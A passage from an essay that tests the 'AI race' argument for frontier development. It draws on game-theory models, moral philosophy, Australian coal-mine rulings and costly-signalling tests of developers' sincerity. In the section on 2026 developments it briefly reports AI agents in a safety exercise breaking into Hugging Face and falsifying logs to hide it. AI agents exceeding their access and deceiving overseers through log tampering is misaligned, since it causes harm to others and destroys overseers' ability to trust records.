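*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

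A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its choice alone, when these two effects balance:

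s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n),

with safety never going above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, which gives the following results.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (µ) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% |

These figures show what affects the risk in the model, but they are not forecasts. Going from two teams to five raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. This is a problem for a developer that justifies joining a race by its good intentions, since every team in the model has the same intentions and an extra team still raises the risk. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the low-capability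 teams that take risks are less likely to win.

Enmity has an even larger effect. A developer has a high *e* if it thinks it matters enormously who builds the first powerful AI, and the belief that its own participation in the race improves the outcome is of this kind. If every developer believes this about itself, they will all take more risks to win, even if one of them is right.

In the model, a rival's closeness also matters. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 1 ahead chooses complete safety. For two teams with µ and *e* both at 1, knowing one another's capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 50% to about 67%.

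### Is it really an arms race?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that people assume they are in an arms race without checking the payoffs. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 units from it. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe and nobody gains anything. Your own average payoffs become:

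| | Other passes | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pass** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Your best move is now to match the other player, as in the stag hunt. Grace says that a low enough risk of catastrophe would turn this back into an arms race, and that a high enough risk would make building pointless. If *d* is the probability of catastrophe, building alone gives you 9 − 20*d*, which is worse than passing once *d* exceeds 45%. If the other player builds, you do better by building too unless *d* exceeds 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player wants to build only if the other does.

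Grace chose these numbers for illustration, and the loss from a catastrophe might be far more than 10 units. If it is 100, building alone becomes worse than passing once *d* exceeds about 8%. The other threshold stays at 90%, because when the other player builds, you face the catastrophe whether you build or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this point to answer optimists about restraint. It argues that because a catastrophe would hurt every player, the loss cancels out of the comparison, and the fear of coming second decides the matter. In Grace's game, this is true only when the rival is going to build anyway, so the cancellation can't be evidence that the rival will build.

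Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) because she found that people struggled to separate racing from being in a race. She compares developers to chess champions who play hard at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this shows that they may keep doing it, but not that it is a good idea, so her point weakens the claim that racing is wise more than the claim that rivals will continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them. People who think this way would continue even against their own interests.

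Others have since built more detailed models. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states racing toward superintelligence, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, compared with none for pausing. They then vary how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. They find four possible situations:

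- Both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
- Both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the stag hunt.
- The leader prefers to pause, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last of these is a reason to doubt that a leader's restraint will spread. The laggard isn't racing out of fear, so reassuring it wouldn't help. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found that being behind pushes players toward unsafe choices.

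The game in that experiment shows that a race need not be a dilemma. In a single round, two players who both develop unsafely get 2 points each, while two who both play safe get 1 each, so they would be right to race if unsafe play had no other drawback. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster. Mutual restraint is therefore better for them only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Developers who think the risk is much lower may have no interest in an agreement, however well it is enforced.

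In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits grow by 30% a year if both firms race and by 15% if both keep pace with safety. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if racing exposes them to a constant risk of disaster of more than 15% a year, but that does not guarantee that they will. At low levels of risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, and at high levels only keeping pace is.

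Fudenberg and Koh's model counts only the firms' lost profits, not other people's lives, so the firms could restrain themselves without altruism. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose once and can't react, so learning that a rival is close only frightens them. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same information to check that a rival is keeping its word. A developer that blames secrecy for the failure of an agreement should therefore be willing to open its own laboratories to inspection.

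Musk's choice between spectator and participant also leaves out a third option, doing safety work that a rival can use. In another model, Grace gave each side a budget to divide between speed and safety, and assumed that half of one side's safety work also protects the other. For one plausible set of numbers, a side whose opponent puts everything into speed still does best by putting everything into safety. It then has no chance of winning, but the opponent wins with a much safer system than it would have built alone. Grace says these models are probably not very good, and the result depends on the opponent using the safety work, but it shows that a developer can't simply compare competing with doing nothing.

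### The careful entrant's sum

The strongest version of the race claim is about safety. A careful company says that if it stays out, a less careful one will win. In an article for Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob, who would be less careful, might sprint anyway.

Suppose a rival working alone would create a 12% risk of catastrophe. A more careful developer would create an 8% risk and, if it enters the race, has an even chance of winning. The average risk falls to 10%, so entering seems to help. But if competition makes both companies cut corners and adds 3 points to each one's risk, the risks become 15% and 11%, and the average is 13%. Entering has then raised the risk above the original 12%, although the entrant is still the safer of the two.

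Entry reduces the risk only if competition adds less risk than the entrant's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage. Here that product is 0.5 × 4, so the break-even point is an increase of 2 points. For an entrant with the same safety advantage but a one-in-four chance of winning, it would be 1 point.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
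| Competition changes nothing | 12% | 10% |
| Both companies' risks rise by 2 points | 12% | 12% |
| Both companies' risks rise by 3 points | 12% | 13% |
| One chance in four that the rival would have stopped | 9% | 10% |
| Both companies build their systems, and either could cause a catastrophe | 12% | 19% |

The last two rows leave out any corner-cutting. If the rival might stop when the careful developer does, and both stopping would remove the danger, the risk of staying out is lower than 12%. Entering no longer reduces the risk once the chance of the rival stopping is more than one in six. So with these numbers, being 80% sure that the rival would proceed is not enough to justify entering.

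The final row drops the assumption that only the winner's system matters. Armstrong and colleagues also make this assumption, and it is reasonable if the first powerful AI determines the outcome. If both companies release dangerous systems and the risks are independent, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.88 × 0.92, or about 81%. In that case, the careful company adds its own risk without removing its rival's.

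The entrant's own figure needs checking too. Few companies consider themselves more reckless than their rivals, and if this entrant's true risk is 10% instead of 8%, the break-even point falls from 2 points to 1. Outside auditors could compare the two companies' testing and security. Measuring how much each company's presence changes the other's behavior would be harder, but auditors could check whether test periods became shorter after a rival's launch.

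The sum also includes only catastrophe. A developer may care which country ends up with a powerful technology, or believe that AI will cure diseases sooner if more companies work on it. The developer can add these benefits, but then it has to add other harms too, such as misuse or a war between the countries involved.

### If it is all true, is it permissible?

Even if a careful developer passes every factual test and would reduce the risk from 12% to 10% by taking part, it would still be helping to build something with a 10% chance of killing a great many people who never agreed to the risk. Whether the lower risk makes this permissible is a moral question, and philosophers have argued about similar ones for decades.

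Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. When they start to feel guilty, each instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can claim that he harmed nobody, though the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover argued that we should count each bandit's contribution as a share of the total harm. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it adds only a little to a large danger.

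A bandit might instead say that if he stayed at home, someone else would take his share. Glover considered this a different argument, and counting shares does not defeat it, since the villagers would lose the same number of beans. To reject it, someone who judges acts by their results would have to point to side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

Derek Parfit offered another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Two developers who each continue because the other will are in much the same position, since they could prevent the harm if both stopped. The reply works less well against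 a developer that would lower the risk by taking part, because neither shooter made the death less likely.

Bernard Williams invented a case closer to this. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs a job to support his family. An older colleague can find him one in a laboratory that researches these weapons. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more eagerly. The results seem better if George accepts. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George merely as a means of producing good results, and his deepest commitments as just one more item in the calculation. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what other people do.

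An obvious reply is that the weapons' victims gain nothing from George's integrity. If his slowness in the laboratory would save lives, his refusal may look like concern for his own moral purity. The case also weakens the race claim less than it might seem to, because Williams was defending George's refusal, and George could be permitted either to refuse the job or to take it. Williams gives a developer's employees a reason not to feel obliged to help, but a critic needs a further argument to show that helping is wrong.

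George's situation also differs from a developer's because there is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the eager chemist out. A new AI company doesn't take a rival's place, and the rival can work just as eagerly as before, or more so. A researcher who joins an existing company may be more like George if the company would otherwise have hired someone less careful.

In a 1991 paper, the business ethicist Ronald Green argued that "everyone's doing it" is sometimes a moral justification, and proposed five conditions for deciding when it is. They include whether holding back would do any good and what the person who held back would lose. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to pay the staff for all the time they spend cleaning up, but no other restaurant in town does. If paying them would bankrupt the restaurant and the staff would end up working for its competitors on the old terms, we might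 forgive the owner for following the local custom while campaigning for a better law.

The defense that everyone is doing it works best when the harm is modest and the people affected are already part of the arrangement. A company's losses justify much less when the risk falls on millions of strangers. Developers also can't yet say that everyone is doing it in the relevant sense, because nobody has built the superintelligence they fear. They can only predict that others will build it. In Bartling and Özdemir's experiments, people relied on this kind of excuse mainly where no clear norm condemned the act.

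Even if taking part is permissible, it remains so only while the facts that justified it hold. A company that enters a race because it is more careful than its rival has to stay more careful. Once it has cut enough corners to pass the break-even point, it can no longer use that argument, even if its rival has not improved.

### Market substitution in court

Courts have ruled on a similar argument about coal. Mining companies often say that refusing a new mine would not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, because customers would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. Australian lawyers call this the market substitution argument. Like the AI race argument, it depends on what others would do if one actor stopped.

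In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company appealed against the refusal of its Rocky Hill coal mine in New South Wales. Brian Preston, chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, refused consent. *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), an article on the Australian law blog AUSPUBLAW, explains that he could dismiss the substitution argument because he examined the latest expert evidence, including evidence on the demand for coal. Climate Change Laws of the World, a database of climate cases, adds that he was also unpersuaded that other projects might offset the mine's emissions.

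Preston gave two answers. One was the factual point that the company had not shown that a refusal would cause another mine to open and produce the same emissions. The other was closer to a moral principle. He reasoned that if a mine's effects are unacceptable, they do not become acceptable because another mine, which may never exist, might cause the same effects. The two answers are easier to accept together than separately. A judge who knew that another mine would replace this one would have to rely on the principle alone, and would then face the same difficulty as George.

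Other decision-makers in the state followed him. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, the state's planning commission rejected the large Bylong coal project later in 2019 for similar climate reasons.

In Queensland, Waratah Coal argued that its mine would make no difference to total emissions because its coal would displace lower-quality coal. Mallesons' *Land court refuses Queensland coal mine on environment and human rights grounds* reports that the judge rejected this "perfect substitution" argument, noting that if the company's coal displaced anything, it would probably be other high-quality coal. We can likewise ask what a careful AI developer would displace. If it attracts researchers and investors who would otherwise have gone to another careful company, its arrival may not weaken a reckless one.

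An environmental group asked Australia's environment minister to reconsider several coal projects because of their effects on the climate. She declined to treat the projects' emissions as a likely cause of harm to places that federal law protects, partly because buyers could get coal from other sources. When the group challenged her in the Federal Court of Australia, she did not dispute that burning coal has contributed to climate change, or that it harms those places. The court rejected the challenge in 2023, and the full court rejected the group's appeal in 2024. Biju and Kumar report in *Australian court rejects green group's appeal plea on Whitehaven's Narrabri judgment* that the group also failed in a further attempt over the Narrabri mine.

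These outcomes are less contradictory than they look. Preston was deciding for himself whether the mine should go ahead, so he had to judge the substitution argument on its merits. The federal judges were reviewing whether the minister had acted lawfully, so they could uphold her decision without finding that other coal would replace the coal from these mines. In New South Wales, the mining company had to prove its claim about the market, while in the federal case the environmental group had to show that the minister had made a legal error.

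The outcome of a dispute about the race claim can also depend on which side has the burden of proof. That side may fail simply because good evidence is scarce, whether the developer has to show that its rivals would proceed or its critics have to show that the rivals would stop.

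## Testing whether a speaker's conduct fits the race claim

When there is little good evidence about rivals, we have to rely partly on what developers tell us, so it helps to know whether they behave as if they believe it. A conduct test checks whether a speaker behaves as someone acting for the stated reason would.

Suppose a shopkeeper says he opens on Sundays only because the shop across the street does. While both shops open, we can't test his claim, because he would do the same if he simply wanted the Sunday trade. If the other shop starts closing on Sundays, we can check whether he still opens. Similarly, a developer that races because of its rivals and one that races for profit will both train larger models and release them quickly while the race continues. They would behave differently if the rivals fell far behind, or if a law held every company back at once. Experimenters create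 such situations by changing how much people stand to gain. Observers of real companies have to wait for them to arise, or look for promises that would require one kind of company to give up more than the other.

### Whether the stated reason does any work

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a customer who gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it and tells herself that the newspaper seller is a fool, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that everyone keeps the money in such cases. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen someone else do it.

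Philosophers usually say that people rationalize when the justification they offer differs from what explains their belief or action. Schwitzgebel and Ellis trace this view to Audi's *Rationalization and rationality* (1985), among others. They add that the hidden cause, such as wanting money, also biases the search for justifications. They diagnose rationalization by asking two questions. If the justification had not been available, would the person have stayed about as confident, either by finding another one or by giving up on justifying the belief? And without the preference, would the person have found the justification good enough? For an AI developer, we can ask whether it would have found another reason to build the same systems if it had no rivals, and whether its argument about rivals would have convinced it if it had nothing to gain.

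Neither question is decisive. Schwitzgebel and Ellis note that even highly motivated people sometimes give up a conclusion when they can't find a plausible reason for it, and that a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds an excellent reason.

They also exclude deliberate lies from their definition, since rationalizers must at least weakly accept their own justifications. So a company's leaders could believe the race claim even if it isn't the reason for their conduct. Such leaders would carry on if their rivals stopped, but so would leaders who were lying, so a failed conduct test doesn't distinguish self-deception from dishonesty. *Rationalization as performative pretense* complicates the distinction by treating this kind of self-justification as closer to pretense than to belief. In any of these cases, we should give the speaker's word less weight.

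Asking executives to examine their own motives can't settle whether they are rationalizing, because people tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that this affects accusers too, and that quickly assuming others are rationalizing can be a convenient way to dismiss their views. A critic who decides which conduct counts only after reading a company's record can nearly always find a failure, so it is better to choose the tests before reading it.

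### Conduct that is expensive to fake

Economists have studied how people who have a reason to mislead can show that they mean what they say. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't tell in advance which applicants will work well. In his example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones 2. A unit of education costs weaker applicants 1, in money and effort combined, and stronger ones one half.

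Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The stronger applicants study, because they keep 1.25 after paying for their education. The weaker ones would keep only 0.5, so they don't study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart even if the education taught them nothing useful. Education no longer distinguishes the groups if the employer asks for less than 1 unit, because everyone studies, or for more than 2, because nobody does.

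Support for a law can work like the education requirement. A developer that races only because others do loses little from a law that limits every company's most dangerous projects, while one that wants the profits of racing loses a lot. But both will support a law too weak to limit anyone, and both may oppose one so badly written that it would stop useful work without stopping dangerous work.

Support for a strict law is better evidence that a developer acts for its stated reason than support for a weak one. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think it equally likely that a developer is or isn't acting for the reason it gives. A developer acting for that reason would support a strict, well-drafted law 60% of the time, and one that isn't would do so 15% of the time. Supporting the law then raises the probability that the developer acts for its stated reason to 80%, and opposing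 it lowers the probability to 32%. For a weak law, the rates of support might be 90% and 85%, so support would raise the probability only to 51%.

Political scientists ask a similar question about governments that make threats and promises. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared leaders who spend money now, for example by mobilizing troops, with leaders who "tie their hands" by making commitments that voters will punish them for breaking. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledged that real leaders don't always fit this logic. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are future payments that a government must make whatever happens, and reducible costs are payments made now that it can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments, reducible costs made people more credible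 even when small, while the other three kinds did so only when large.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) applied these ideas to how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think spending money in advance proves little, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from being trusted, and so would also pay. They see more promise in a deposit held by a third party, which the government would lose if it broke its commitment.

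A company's past spending on safety research may be valuable, but it doesn't show that the company would pause. A company that never intended to stop might pay for the same research, especially if it attracted staff and customers. A deposit that the company would lose by breaking a promise to pause is better evidence, provided it is large enough. If carrying on would earn $10 billion, a deposit of $1 billion wouldn't restrain a company that cared only about money. Patell and Guest warn that the gains from powerful AI could outgrow any deposit, and that intentions can change as new people take charge or the same people gain more power. A company that passed a test as a small laboratory may therefore need testing again once it is rich.

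### Six tests

The table applies these ideas to the race claim.

| Question about the developer | Pass | Fail | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it slow down when pressure eases? | It uses a longer lead for testing and safety work | It keeps its pace after its closest rival falls behind | It may slow down only because it lacks chips, or keep going because it sincerely fears a hidden rival |
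| Does it support rules that would bind its rivals as well? | It supports enforceable limits that cover its own best models | It opposes every version, including those that meet its objections | A sincere developer may oppose a badly drafted law, and an insincere one may support a weak law or one that burdens smaller competitors |
| Does it publish a conditional offer to stop, with a means of verification? | It names its conditions and agrees to inspections | It says vaguely that it would stop if everyone did | It may choose conditions that nobody can meet, while a sincere developer may keep quiet because of antitrust law or trade secrets |
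| Does it say the same to investors, regulators and the public? | It gives them all the same account of its lead and the danger | It tells regulators that rivals are months behind and investors that they are years behind | Consistency may only show that it has a disciplined press office |
| Does it accept the argument when a rival uses it? | It accepts the rival's reasoning, or names a difference that outsiders can check | It calls the rival reckless for reasoning as it does | It may accept the rival's excuse in order to protect its own |
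| Did it say in advance what evidence would change its mind? | It named a finding and a date, and acted when the time came | It finds a new reason whenever an old one fails | It may name evidence that will never appear, and a new reason is sometimes a good one |

A sincere developer that is wrong about its rivals can pass all six.

It is hard to tell when pressure has eased. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The scenario is illustrative and concerns countries, but it suggests that a company's leaders might have more time than they think. But Gan also finds that a slowdown can shorten the time a rival would later need to catch up, even if the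 lead stays the same. A sincere developer could therefore save its lead for a more dangerous stage, though it would be easier to believe if it had said beforehand when that stage would come.

According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no single company can credibly slow down on its own, and laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules that bind every company at the same time. A developer worried only about being slowed down alone should welcome such rules. If it opposes a bill, we can check whether it still objects after legislators fix the fault it complained about. Schwitzgebel and Ellis expect people who are rationalizing to look for a new reason once someone refutes the old one. If a company objects first to vague definitions, then to the cost, and then to the choice of regulator, each new objection makes bad drafting seem less likely to be the real problem, although some bills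 do have all three faults.

Support for a law needs the same scrutiny, since a large company may gain from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said that regulation should put fewer hurdles on smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Supporting a law that does this is better evidence of sincerity, because the supporter gains less from it.

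The most direct test is to ask the speaker for a conditional offer, because someone who says "I would stop if they did" has already stated most of one. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests wording for employees, who would promise to leave their work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N people from each leading laboratory signed the same statement. A company could make a similar promise with its own numbers. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme for developers. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would be notified and pause related work. They would resume only after analyzing the danger and taking adequate precautions.

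The more parties an offer to pause requires, the less a developer risks by making it. Fudan University describes an Anthropic proposal for a pause that would depend on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, under effective verification. This condition makes sense if any of them could cause a catastrophe, but a company that never wanted to stop could also safely propose it. Asking for the power to slow down commits a company to even less. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a letter, signed by Amodei among others, that asks for the ability to brake if necessary but doesn't call for a pause. A developer could make a broad offer more convincing by adding a smaller one, such as a short pause if its two closest competitors agreed to the same inspections.

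Verification is possible but not ready to use. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a system that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, monitor the chips, and send new chips only to monitored data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also relies on limits on computing power, because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to judge directly whether a system is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses six layers of checks and how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. Limits on computing power may not be enough if researchers keep finding better methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check restrictions on the research itself, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some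 aren't ready. A developer that promises to stop once verification is perfect is therefore promising very little. It could instead say which checks it would accept now and help pay for the others.

A developer could offer to pause and later honestly withdraw the offer because monitoring could no longer keep up. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from cooperating. But both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project would take less time to reach the level where development stopped, and the other side would have less time to respond. In his example, the pause becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the pause can't start. Critics would therefore need to know why a developer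 withdrew its offer before concluding that its conduct failed the test.

Contradictions between what a company tells different audiences are easier to find, though not always easier to interpret. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes a credible signal as a pledge whose maker will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for breaking it. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so its statements to them may be more reliable than its speeches. But companies also tend to boast to investors, so a contradiction shows that at least one audience heard something untrue, but not which. A company can also have good reasons to tell regulators more than it tells the public. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* points out that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. The test should therefore count incompatible statements against a company, but not mere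 omissions.

The newspaper customer would fail the test about rivals, since she excuses herself but would condemn anyone else. A developer that rejects its rival's version of the race claim may be doing the same thing, unless it can point to a relevant difference. Outsiders can check whether it tests its models for longer, but saying that it has better intentions isn't much use, because the rival will say that too.

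A speaker can also pass this test for a bad reason. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine the customer later watching someone keep extra change from a café worker. She reasons that it must be all right, because it was all right when she did it. Her judgments are consistent, but both depend on the original rationalization. Developers that excuse one another may be consistent in the same way.

Specific forecasts make it harder to change the argument after the fact. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that making concrete predictions that events can prove wrong may help people correct their biases. A developer could write, "If no competitor has matched our current model by the end of next year, we will delay the next one by six months." Anyone could then check whether the developer kept that commitment. A developer that skips the delay and gives a new reason isn't necessarily rationalizing, because people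 who begin with a biased belief sometimes find good grounds for it later. We should judge the new reason on its merits, but we have less reason to take the developer at its word.

Passing six tests does not provide six independent pieces of evidence, because one skillful policy team could arrange several of the passes. Once critics publish their tests, companies can also learn to pass the ones that require little sacrifice. A single pass that required a company to give up a year's lead may be stronger evidence than five that required no sacrifice.

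### Trusting the speaker and testing the argument

Conduct tests help us decide whether a speaker is sincere and how far to trust their word. Only the premise tests can show whether the argument is sound. Neither kind of test can replace the other, since a claim's accuracy doesn't depend on the speaker's sincerity.

In the earlier calculation, an interested developer's word raised our estimate of the chance that its rival would proceed only from 50% to about 54%. Suppose the developer's conduct now convinces us completely that it says what it believes. Its belief could still be wrong, since people who worry about a rival may expect the worst. If it would expect the rival to proceed in 95% of the cases where the rival would, and in 50% of the cases where the rival wouldn't, its statement raises our estimate from 50% to about 66%. The estimate would reach 82%, as it did with a disinterested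 expert, only if the developer judged its rivals as well as the expert does, and a conduct test doesn't measure that.

One developer's conduct can be direct evidence about a premise in another's argument. Suppose two developers each say that they would stop if the other did, and each passes every conduct test. If both are sincere, their race claims fail, because each is wrong to think the other would proceed. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, lists competitors among those who would benefit from credible signals, because a company that knows its rival is taking precautions may not have to cut corners to keep up. For these two developers, a published offer that the other could verify would show good faith and also remove the reason each gives for continuing.

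## The tests applied to AI developers in 2025 and 2026

AI developers gave critics much more to test in 2026, because several of them slowed down, or said they wanted to, after a run of accidents. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and by the end of November his company had postponed its next model.

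We can use this record to grade the factual premises of the race claim, and then the developers' conduct, as supported, contradicted or undetermined.

### How close the rivals are

The premise that a rival is close is well supported, at least for American companies. Ten days after Amodei's September appeal, Anthropic released a new model, and OpenAI released one minutes later. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. These dates come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. It also reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

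Amodei has an interest in this estimate, since a narrow lead makes the race claim more persuasive. But a narrow lead is also awkward for the head of a newly listed company to report to shareholders, and other evidence suggests the lead is narrow. In early November the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one public index. Astra had come out about two months earlier, so by this measure the Chinese lag is shorter than Amodei estimated.

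That measure probably makes the Chinese company look closer to the American leaders than it is. An index can only compare models that people outside the laboratories can use, and people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that both companies hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticized Anthropic's policy change in February, also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. If they are right, the premise holds for a company worried about OpenAI or Google but is doubtful for one worried about China.

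China may also be close to the United States in AI partly because of American technology. The measures Amodei supports include protection against model theft and limits on unauthorized distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. If these accusations are accurate, they are also a reason to think some Chinese companies would slow down if the Americans did.

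### Whether they would carry on

Developers use the race claim about two different sets of rivals, and the evidence differs for each.

The heads of several rival American companies have said they would like to slow down too. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with other laboratories, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui adds that agreement might be difficult to reach. When Amodei published his appeal a day or so later, Altman endorsed it and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

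The speakers gave up nothing by making these statements. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't think the industry needed to slow down, and told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel.

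So it looks true that at least one American rival would continue whatever happened, but false that all of them would. Whether one holdout is enough to make a pause pointless, as a developer might argue, depends on how far behind it is, because a company that trails by a year can't overtake the others during a three-month pause.

For China, the premise is undetermined. Chinese companies say they want general AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's primary objective. Chinese laboratories also released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. But many of these are cheap models that customers can download and run themselves, and a company can do well in that business by following closely without ever leading. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services,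 and a country could meet its adoption targets without building a superintelligence.

Specialists interpret China's position differently. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing accepts that the countries are competing but expected them to find things to discuss, such as AI's effect on youth employment. We can't tell from either view what Beijing would do if the American companies stopped, because they haven't. China's leaders would also have to decide whether to believe that they had stopped. They have heard President Trump say that "whoever wins AI, wins," which gives them a race argument of their own.

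### Whether restraint would change a rival's behavior

A developer that uses the AI race to justify itself must also claim that its own restraint would not change how fast or how carefully its rivals work. The most damaging evidence against this claim comes from Amodei, who thinks Anthropic influences its rivals all the time.

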